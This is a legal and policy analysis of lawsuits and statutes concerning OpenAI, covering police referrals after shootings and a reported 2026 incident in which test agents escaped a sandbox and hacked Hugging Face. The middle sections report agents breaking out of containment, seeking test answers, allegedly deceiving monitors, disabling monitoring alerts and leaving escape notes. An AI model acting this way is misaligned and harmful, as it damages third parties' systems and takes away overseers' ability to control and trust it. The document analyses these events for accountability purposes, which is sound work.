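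The best reply is that by the time OpenAI considers a referral, its software has usually flagged the conversation and its staff have read it, so the user has already lost some privacy. Careful review also reduces false alarms. If reviewers in the example above wrongly reported only one innocent user in a million, nearly half of the reports would be correct. Police may also know about earlier threats or access to weapons, which a technology company can't see. According to Perry, Uthmeier argued that OpenAI should have alerted officers in the Florida State case so that they could "make their own criminal threat assessment".

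Tumbler Ridge also shows that banning a user is a poor substitute for a referral to the police. After the ban, OpenAI could no longer monitor the attacker's first account, and the attacker opened another. When reviewers have found a conversation violent enough to justify a ban, it is reasonable to refer the user even if the conversation doesn't reveal a complete plan. That would not justify sending every automated flag to the police. OpenAI should also publish how many people it reports and how many of those reports prove unfounded, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether its threshold for referral is too high or too low. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about referrals but did not commit the company to publishing any figures.

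Even a good referral rule would not have helped much at Florida State, because Ikner allegedly asked the most revealing questions in the hours and minutes before the attack, leaving human reviewers and the police very little time. A model that refused to answer might have done more good. In Tumbler Ridge, a referral would have given the police almost eight months to act.

### Prosecution and political pressure

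Canada obtained written commitments 16 days after the shooting, although the most important change was probably already in place. Canadian ministers could ask for specific remedies, such as a contact point for the police, without proving that anyone at OpenAI was at fault. Florida opened its criminal investigation a year after the attack and has not announced a charge in the more than seven months since. A criminal court could punish OpenAI for what it did in 2025, but it would be poorly suited to writing a general rule on when to report users.

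Florida has a great advantage over Canada because it can demand documents. Canadian ministers had to rely largely on OpenAI's account, and a magazine later published more about the attacker's conversations than the company had disclosed in its letter. The commitments in that letter were also voluntary. If OpenAI quietly dropped one, Canada would have to show that the company had misled consumers, or pass a law.

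The threat of prosecution may also discourage companies from monitoring conversations. Because recklessness depends on what a company knew, a company that reviews more conversations collects more evidence that prosecutors could use against it. Courts can limit this incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but it is hard to prove that a company kept its monitoring weak to avoid knowing. Prosecutors could reduce the problem by giving companies credit for prompt reports.

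Canadian officials have since sought stronger measures than OpenAI's promises. British Columbia has hired law firms in Vancouver and California to explore ways to hold the company accountable (Global News, *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed a federal online safety bill in June but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). After the Mother Jones report, she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant the existing bill or a new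 one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

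## The Hugging Face breach and California's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI's own experiment caused the harm, and no customer took part. In the Florida and Tumbler Ridge cases, by contrast, a person planned the violence, and the dispute is over what OpenAI should have noticed and done. Existing law fits a case like the Hugging Face breach poorly, because legislators wrote the reporting rules with deaths and disasters in mind and consumer-protection law mainly concerns what companies sell.

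### How the breach happened

OpenAI tested how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released, could attack computer systems. For the test, it switched off the filters that normally block such attacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. According to OpenAI's account in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

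About 700 AI agents took part in the breach, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An agent is software that uses a model to work through a task with little human direction. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The California Department of Justice later put the attack's length at roughly two and a half days, though early reports had described it as lasting hours. Over the longer period, the events average almost five a minute, which automated monitoring should be able to detect.

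The known damage was modest for an attack of that size. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or its own services.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without OpenAI's help. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. According to OpenAI's account in California's complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days afterwards. Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, citing Reuters, adds that someone had already alerted the FBI by then. OpenAI publicly identified its models on 21 July, more than a week after the attack, which took place over a weekend no later than 11 and 12 July.

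More incidents came to light over the following months, including unauthorized access to US government websites and an Australian Medicare portal. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI said on 30 September that it had sent notices to 100 third parties. OpenAI notified organizations if its models had bypassed their security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed their websites or services. Some of the 100 may therefore have had only a slow website, so the number is not a count of successful break-ins.

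### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. OpenAI knew about the breach by 21 July, so any report to the Office was due by 5 August.

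KQED reported that OpenAI had no such duty because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and one of them makes both reasons doubtful.

| Kind of incident | Does it require actual harm? | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
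| Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) without authorization, causing death or injury | Yes | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Yes | Far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Yes | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
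| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | No | Arguable |

The rule on deception is the only one that mentions evaluations, and its exemption is narrower than KQED suggests. It covers a test designed to make a model deceive its developer in this way, whereas OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. OpenAI could argue that a realistic hacking test encourages a model to get around any obstacle, including the company's own controls. But if a court accepted that argument, almost any escape during a hacking test would be exempt, even one that OpenAI had tried to prevent.

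OpenAI's better defence is that the models may not have deceived anyone. They appear to have left the sandbox by defeating a security measure, which can be done without deception. Disguising their activity from OpenAI's monitors, however, would count as deception. In California's lawsuit over the breach, Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If he can show that they did so during the July attack, the case for a duty to report becomes much stronger.

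A court would also have to decide whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A coordinated attack by hundreds of agents is some evidence of that, because SB 53 lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. But the agents were looking for test answers, and an attack involving five datasets is far from causing $1 billion in damage.

KQED is therefore probably right that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, but the question is closer than its article suggests. Some of OpenAI's other incidents seem more likely to have required a report. In October, the company disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exemption for evaluations would not apply, though a court would still have to find deception and an increased catastrophic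 risk.

SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one without the public knowing. California would have learned little from a report about the Hugging Face breach beyond what OpenAI announced on 21 July. A duty to report would matter more for incidents OpenAI has not published. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to California's investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27.

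### New York's law and proposals for change

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but rises to $3 million for later ones.

The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered the breach more clearly. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting without a user's request, if this provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to SB 53. A similar breach in 2027 would therefore probably raise the same questions about deception and testing in New York as in California, with less time to answer them.

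A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, has a wider exemption. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. They would also have to report certain events, including loss of control and a model hiding its actions from monitoring, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that this applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The exemption would have covered the Hugging Face breach, perhaps because the bill was drafted three days before Hugging Face disclosed it.

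Legislators have a good reason to exempt tests. Safety researchers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and a developer that had to report it every time might run fewer tests. That reason no longer applies once a test affects somebody outside the company. A legislature could keep the exemption for anything that stays within the developer's own systems and require a report as soon as a model reaches a third party's. The Hugging Face breach would clearly have required a report under that rule.

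State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but that more work remained. He had softened the bill to get it past industry opposition and the governor, who had vetoed an earlier bill of his. Any attempt to widen the definition would probably meet the same opposition, although legislators can now cite a real incident.

### The letter from 15 attorneys general

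Fifteen Republican attorneys general sent Altman a letter dated 3 August and published on 4 August. The signed copy posted by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) includes Arkansas among the signatories. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists Alaska instead, apparently by mistake.

The attorneys general argued that OpenAI had plenty of warning. They cited press reports that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected. Four people familiar with how OpenAI trains its models told reporters that several evaluations often ran at once and produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. The letter relied on public reporting for these claims, so OpenAI's internal records might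 confirm, explain or contradict them.

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of evidence, including everything about the breach, the unreleased model, earlier unauthorized access and staff concerns about testing. They also demanded that it not penalize any employee for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activity. Finally, they asked it to stop internal evaluations that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks until it showed it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way".

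Only the demand about evidence gave the states much immediate leverage, because OpenAI would risk court sanctions if it destroyed relevant records. The demand about staff added no legal protection, though it would make it harder for OpenAI to excuse retaliation as an oversight. The attorneys general could not make OpenAI stop its tests without a court order. The letter contained no questions for OpenAI and set no deadline for a reply, although Pennsylvania presented it as a call for transparency.

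Stopping the tests would also have weakened OpenAI's safety framework, which depends on knowing whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold for hacking. That is difficult to find out without letting the model try to hack. OpenAI relied on such tests when it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September, though it is not clear whether any of them took place after the letter. A demand that OpenAI have outsiders check the sandbox before each test would have addressed the danger more directly and been easier to defend in court.

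The Alabama Attorney General (2026), one of the signatories, went further on 24 August and announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the breach. The state is investigating possible violations of its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws, according to State AG Report's *Alabama AG Marshall Launches Investigation into OpenAI Data Breach*.

### The dismissed safety staff

Within two months of the demand to protect employees, OpenAI had fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent AI safety evaluators, according to Duball, who cited the Wall Street Journal. The firings had taken place by 2 October. One of the three confirmed that they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations involved in reviewing the Hugging Face breach. A company spokesperson said the employees had "mishandled sensitive information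 outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required.

OpenAI's explanation may be accurate, since even someone whose job is to talk to outside reviewers can share things they shouldn't, such as another company's data or details of an unpatched weakness. What the three shared is not public, so it is too early to call the dismissals retaliation. But the timing was bad for OpenAI, because its public defence relies partly on independent review of the breach, and reviewers need employees who feel free to answer their questions.

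SB 53's whistleblower protections might not help the three. They cover certain safety employees who report a serious danger, but only if they report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to deal with it. Outside evaluators are not on that list. But California employers generally cannot stop staff from reporting suspected violations of law to the government. Bonta can ask the three for any relevant evidence they have, even if they signed confidentiality agreements.

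### From investigation to subpoena

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation of the breach, though he had, in his words, been "engaged with this incident since the start". He was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with state law on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. The list shows the range of his powers, but it does not mean he suspected OpenAI of violating each of these laws.

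California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and announced it on 1 October, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena sought more detail on the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Bonta said developers had a "moral and legal responsibility" not to cause cyberattacks, whether during testing or after release. Including testing matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal experiment, and one of them was not yet on sale.

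The 2025 restructuring agreement gave Bonta contacts at OpenAI before he had a subpoena, because it entitles his office to regular meetings with senior executives. It helped him much less with evidence, since it sets no deadline for reporting incidents. It is not publicly known whether the nonprofit's safety committee knew how OpenAI ran these tests. OpenAI could say it had followed the agreed procedure if the committee had approved them, but if nobody had told the committee, Bonta could ask whether it had any power over safety in practice.

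A breach of the agreement would also have been an awkward basis for the case Bonta eventually brought. Courts do not usually treat a broken contract as an unlawful business practice by itself. He would still have had to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair, misleading or illegal under some other law, which he could do without relying on the agreement.

California and OpenAI disagree about how the company answered the subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The messages described selected incidents only in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI did supply the figure of more than 80 incidents, so it gave investigators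 at least one important fact it had not published.

Bonta sued 47 days after serving the subpoena announced in October, instead of asking a court to enforce the subpoenas. A lawsuit allows him to demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision while also seeking changes to OpenAI's tests. But he had to commit to specific accusations before he had seen most of OpenAI's internal records.

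### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that he had filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance.

In its deception claim, California alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure sandboxes, and told the public that experimental testing took place "under strict control and with constant oversight". In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. The claim is fairly strong if the assurances were that definite and the signs that clear. OpenAI could argue that few people choose a chatbot because of how the company isolates its experiments. Bonta could answer that businesses connecting OpenAI's agents to their own systems would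 care a great deal.

Bonta also called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Good evidence outside the complaint supports this. In April, a researcher had challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed test system and send a message. KQED reported that the model did so and also found a way to reach the wider internet. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that one focus of the job was the possibility of models getting through a company's infrastructure to reach their objectives. Herbert-Voss also called this a really difficult problem to defend against. OpenAI could use that to argue that a company may foresee a danger without having a reliable way to prevent it.

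California's criticism that OpenAI removes safeguards during experiments is weaker, because a test of hacking ability with the safeguards on would mostly measure the safeguards. The better criticism is that OpenAI tested models without safeguards in an environment with an exploitable flaw and did not notice when they left it.

Criminal law would have been harder to use than Bonta's civil claims, which do not require him to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes intentional access, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing deliberately would probably have violated the act.

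### The nuisance claim

A public nuisance unreasonably interferes with a right shared by a community or a large number of people, such as when a factory pollutes a town's air. A nuisance claim avoids a difficulty with consumer law, because it doesn't require Hugging Face to be OpenAI's customer or anyone to have relied on a promise. Bonta's theory is that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

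California courts don't limit nuisance law to hazards like factory pollution. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a judgment requiring paint manufacturers to help pay for removing the hazard they created by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. That precedent helps Bonta because he also alleges that OpenAI knew about the danger. But unlike lead paint, which stays on a wall until someone removes it, a hacking test ends. OpenAI will probably argue that it has already repaired its test environment, so a court has nothing left to abate.

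California responds that the danger continued. It cites the similar attacks that came to light after July, one of which gave OpenAI's agents administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. It also cites the October report about disabled monitoring and a later research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. This evidence supports the argument that repairing one sandbox would not be enough. But it comes largely from OpenAI's own publications, and a company that sees its publications used in court may publish less.

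OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company says that since the breach it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing such behavior. These changes may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary. The complaint about being singled out is a weaker legal defence, because a violation is still unlawful if other companies commit it too. But it does raise a real problem of fairness. KQED reported that in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed such escapes, and other developers' models may have escaped without the companies disclosing it.

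### What California can win

California seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair-competition law. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the maximum would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for every Californian who received a misleading statement. California also wants restitution and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, but the profit from a failed experiment would be hard to calculate.

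An injunction could change more, because a judge could order OpenAI to have outsiders verify that a sandbox is isolated, to monitor experimental agents in real time, and to tell Bonta within days if one escapes. The requirement to report escapes would give California incident reports that SB 53 may not require, though only from OpenAI. The order would have to be specific enough for OpenAI to know how to comply, yet still make sense for models more capable than those that attacked Hugging Face. A general command to "test safely" would probably be too vague, and a list of today's technical controls might soon be out of date.

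No court had ruled on any of the allegations by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after being served to respond to a complaint, so OpenAI may not have to respond until mid-December or later.

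## Florida's lawsuit to stop OpenAI developing new models

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, more than five months before California did. Its complaint concerned ChatGPT and did not ask the court to halt new models. On 28 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County to stop the company from developing new models without independent guardrails. He based this very large demand on a consumer-protection statute.

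### The ten claims

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman as defendants. Four of its ten claims rely on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's counterpart to Section 5 of the FTC Act:

- unfair practices, such as offering ChatGPT to children without checking their age;
- unconscionable practices, which in Florida's account means imposing one-sided terms on users who have no real choice;
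- deceptive statements and omissions about safety, reliability and testing;
- collecting data from children under 13 in breach of a federal privacy law, which Florida treats as an unfair practice under its own act.

The other six claims are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida pleads the design and warning claims as strict liability, so it would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. But those two claims can succeed only if ChatGPT is legally a product, which OpenAI disputes. The privacy group EPIC supports the general approach, arguing in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* that "no law has an AI exemption".

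Florida wants damages, permanent orders against the alleged practices, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of the act. It alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT's users in the state are under 13. The maximum penalty would be $200 million if a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, but $50,000 if it counted one for each of five misleading statements.

### The statements Florida calls false

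The complaint opens with a screenshot in which OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "built with safety in mind", as Mealey's reported in *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Florida replies, "Not so." The table compares the main statements with Florida's evidence.

| OpenAI's statement | Florida's evidence | Difficulty for Florida |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" | Suicides, shootings and delusions among users | People can have safety in mind and still build something dangerous |
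| Safety is "core to our mission" | A safety team that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power allegedly got 1–2% | The promise of 20% is easy to check, but few consumers would have relied on it |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | No age check on the free version; researchers posing as teenagers got plans for drug use and self-injury | Some of the evidence predates OpenAI's newer protections |
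| ChatGPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Chatbots misrepresented the news in about 45% of answers in one study | The figure covers several chatbots, and buyers may treat the phrase as a boast |
| Advertisements show ChatGPT helping with healthcare | People using AI misdiagnosed themselves as often as people without it | The study suggests that AI didn't help, not that it made diagnosis worse |

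Florida also objects that the advertisements show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business without mentioning that it makes mistakes. An omission can be deceptive, but OpenAI could answer that most adults already know chatbots get things wrong. That answer is weaker when the user is a ten-year-old, or someone who asks about a severe headache and gets a confident reply.

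### One statement under the deception test

The claim about teenagers is Florida's strongest, because a parent could easily act on it. Florida courts use essentially the same test for deception as the FTC.

"Safe by default" has at least two reasonable meanings. OpenAI may mean that it applies protective settings to every account it believes belongs to a teenager. A parent may take it to mean that any teenager who opens ChatGPT gets those settings automatically. If the free version has no age check, as Florida alleges, the statement is false in the second sense, which is enough to make it misleading under that test.

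OpenAI disputes the factual premise. It told Law360 that its protections for minors include a tool that predicts a user's age (*Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*). A court would then need to know how well the tool works. If a million teenagers used ChatGPT and the tool mistook 5% of them for adults, 50,000 would go without the default protections. OpenAI could also argue that the word "helps" doesn't promise complete protection, since a seat belt helps to keep passengers safe even though some die wearing one.

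Timing is a bigger problem for Florida. The post was online when the state sued in June 2026. But Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who allegedly received help from ChatGPT in planning his suicide, died in 2025, before OpenAI introduced parental controls that September. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also published its tests with fake teenage accounts before then. Florida needs evidence about the version of ChatGPT that teenagers were using when OpenAI made the claim, and could get it by repeating the tests in 2026.

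The remaining elements are easier to prove. Parents can't inspect the model, so it is reasonable for them to rely on the company's description, and safety clearly matters when they decide whether to let a child use ChatGPT or pay for it. Florida's separate fraud claim over the same statement is harder to prove, because Florida must show that OpenAI knew the statement was false. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known", but "should have known" describes carelessness, which isn't enough for fraud.

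### The testing of GPT-4o

Florida also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. Its main example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI allegedly learned that Google was about to release a new model, moved its own launch to the day before, and cut months of testing to one week. An employee said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, later admitted that the process had been "squeezed".

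This part of the complaint comes closest to alleging that OpenAI broke a safety policy. Florida alleges that the *Preparedness Framework* required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by experts and outside auditors, and that staff were dismayed that the company treated it as an afterthought. But the complaint uses the framework mainly as evidence of carelessness. It does not quote a specific promise about how long OpenAI would test GPT-4o, so OpenAI can argue that a short test was adequate.

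The link between the short test and the later deaths is also weaker than it looks. According to Florida, Raine and the Tumbler Ridge attacker both used GPT-4o. The catastrophic-risk tests that OpenAI allegedly rushed cover risks such as help with biological weapons, so another month of testing might not have shown that the model flattered distressed users. OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" after an update in April 2025, almost a year after the launch. Florida would do better to ask what OpenAI tested before that update.

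Law360 reported that OpenAI also retired GPT-4o in February 2026, four months before Florida sued. The state can still seek penalties for what OpenAI did in 2024, but a judge deciding whether to restrain the company now will want evidence about its current models.

### Why Florida sued Altman personally

Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which features went into ChatGPT and overruled safety staff who wanted more time with GPT-4o. It also alleges that in 2023 he told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers had said a model did not need a safety review. The general counsel reportedly replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

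These allegations matter because a chief executive is not automatically liable for what the company does. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a Florida appeals court held that an individual can be liable under the state's consumer act for directly participating in the improper dealings. An order from Altman to cut a test short would come much closer to direct participation than his general responsibility for the company would. However, the complaint cites a news article for this allegation, not an internal record, so Florida will need emails or testimony.

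Much of the rest of the complaint's material on Altman is about his character. It covers grievances from colleagues at his first company (Loopt), his departure from the investment firm Y Combinator, and his brief dismissal by OpenAI's board in 2023. Florida's rules of evidence, however, generally don't let a party prove that someone lied on one occasion by showing that he lied on others.

Altman also has a jurisdictional defence. He lives in California, and under *Doe v. Thompson* (1993) Florida courts generally lack jurisdiction over an out-of-state executive for work done elsewhere on the company's behalf, except in cases of fraud or other intentional misconduct. The fraud claim is the only one of the ten that does not name Altman, so Florida will have to fit its allegations against him into the exception.

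Suing Altman does little to strengthen an injunction, because an order against a company normally binds its officers once they know about it. But it puts his own money at risk, which could make a settlement more attractive.

### The dispute over which court hears the case

Florida wrote the complaint so that the case would stay in state court. It brought every claim under Florida law and expressly disclaimed any federal claim. One claim still depends on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires companies to get parental consent before collecting data from children under 13. State attorneys general can enforce COPPA directly, but only in federal court.

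Uthmeier had recently lost in federal court. In August 2025, a judge refused to order Snapchat to comply with a Florida law restricting children's social media accounts, ruling that the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). The judge also refused to send the case back to state court. A federal appeals court later let Florida enforce the law while litigation continued, but the defeat had delayed the state.

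OpenAI moved the new case to federal court anyway. Companies often do this by arguing that the two sides come from different states, but they can't when the plaintiff is a state, because a state is not a citizen of any state. OpenAI argued instead that the references to COPPA raised questions of federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). On 10 July, Florida asked Judge Cannon to send the case back to state court and make OpenAI pay the state's legal costs. It pointed out that many of its allegations, including those about product testing and safety warnings, had nothing to do with COPPA. It also called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

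The federal court sided with Florida and sent the suit back to state court, holding that it had no jurisdiction over state consumer claims built on a violation of federal law, according to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), published on 10 September. The ruling follows an old principle that the plaintiff chooses which law to sue under, and that a state claim does not usually become federal just because it borrows a federal standard.

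The court also rejected complete preemption. Federal law can override state law on the same subject, and a company normally raises this preemption as a defence in whichever court has the case. Preemption is complete only in the few areas where Congress has taken over a subject so thoroughly that any state claim about it counts as federal from the start, and COPPA does not have that effect. OpenAI can still argue in state court that COPPA overrides Florida's data claim, but that defence would not affect the other nine claims.

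### What the September motion asks for

Eighteen days after the report of that ruling, Uthmeier filed a motion for a temporary injunction. As Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*, it asks the court to order OpenAI to:

- stop developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails;
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
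- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards.

Florida also wants limits on ChatGPT's human-like manner, including its use of "I", and on features that prolong conversations. The order on new models would apply to both OpenAI and Altman, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

The new evidence is mostly the agent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach and an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Some of the intrusions happened without OpenAI's knowledge, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026).

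The motion goes well beyond the complaint. In June, Florida asked for limits on collecting young children's data, not a ban on everyone under 18, and it did not mention halting development. Florida courts generally cannot grant relief that a party's pleadings do not request. Uthmeier could answer that the complaint already challenges "designing, offering, and maintaining a dangerous product without adequate safety testing" and asks the court to forbid the practices it describes. But that language covers a product on sale in Florida much better than an experimental model in a California laboratory, so amending the complaint would be safer.

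No hearing or ruling on the motion appears to have become public by early December, more than two months after Uthmeier filed it.

### Whether Florida meets the test for an injunction

A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff has a substantial likelihood of winning, faces irreparable harm, has no adequate remedy in money or other ordinary relief, and seeks an order that serves the public interest. Florida's requests differ a great deal in how well they meet these conditions.

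Florida has a decent chance of winning on at least one statement about safety, and an order to stop making it would burden OpenAI little. The ban on minors would be harder to win, because a practice is unfair only if its benefits do not outweigh the injury. A total ban would stop a 17-year-old from getting help with chemistry homework as well as a 12-year-old from discussing self-harm. Uthmeier said at the June press conference that ChatGPT can be used for "good things", Law360 reported.

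The halt to development has the weakest connection to Florida's claims. The consumer act covers "trade or commerce", and a model that OpenAI has not offered to anyone is hard to fit into that phrase. Hugging Face was not an OpenAI customer misled by an advertisement. Public nuisance law applies more naturally, as it does in California's case, but Florida's nuisance claim concerns what ChatGPT does to its users and their communities. The state would need to add the break-ins to that claim and show how they endangered Floridians.

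Proving irreparable harm should be less of an obstacle. Florida appeals courts have held, in cases including *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), that judges presume irreparable harm and disregard other remedies when the government seeks an injunction to enforce a law that protects the public. Even without that presumption, Florida has a good argument, because damages cannot undo a child's death.

Florida sued on 1 June but waited 119 days to ask for a temporary injunction, and that delay may still count against it. In September, a judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI nudification partly because xAI had sued only days before the ban took effect. A company that truly feared irreparable harm "would have acted more quickly", the judge wrote, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). OpenAI's move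 to federal court explains part of Florida's delay, though the state could have asked the federal judge for emergency relief. The delay is easier to excuse for the request about new models, because OpenAI's most serious known incidents came to light after June.

The public interest is hard to judge because wrongly granting or wrongly refusing an order could be harmful. If the court refuses, another escaped agent might do far more damage than the one at Hugging Face. An order would stop only one developer while its competitors carried on, and might delay models that help defenders find security flaws. OpenAI's two-week pause in some training over the summer suggests that a short halt is practical, but this lawsuit could last for years.

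The order would also have to tell OpenAI exactly what to do. "Independent safety guardrails" does not specify who must be independent, what they must check, or whether a small update to GPT-6 Astra counts as a new model. A clearer order might require a named outside laboratory to confirm that each test environment is sealed before OpenAI runs hacking tests in it. A temporary injunction usually preserves the existing situation until trial, but this one would change how OpenAI develops every model.

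### Whether one state court can govern work in California

A Florida court can hear claims about ChatGPT because OpenAI does business with millions of people there. A court with authority over a company can also order it to do something outside the state, so the location of OpenAI's laboratories would not by itself prevent an order to stop developing new models.

Whether Florida law applies to what happens in those laboratories is a harder question. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court said a state may not use penalties to change a company's lawful conduct in other states. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), it upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. California could set conditions for pork sold within its borders, and farmers elsewhere who wanted to sell there changed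 their methods.

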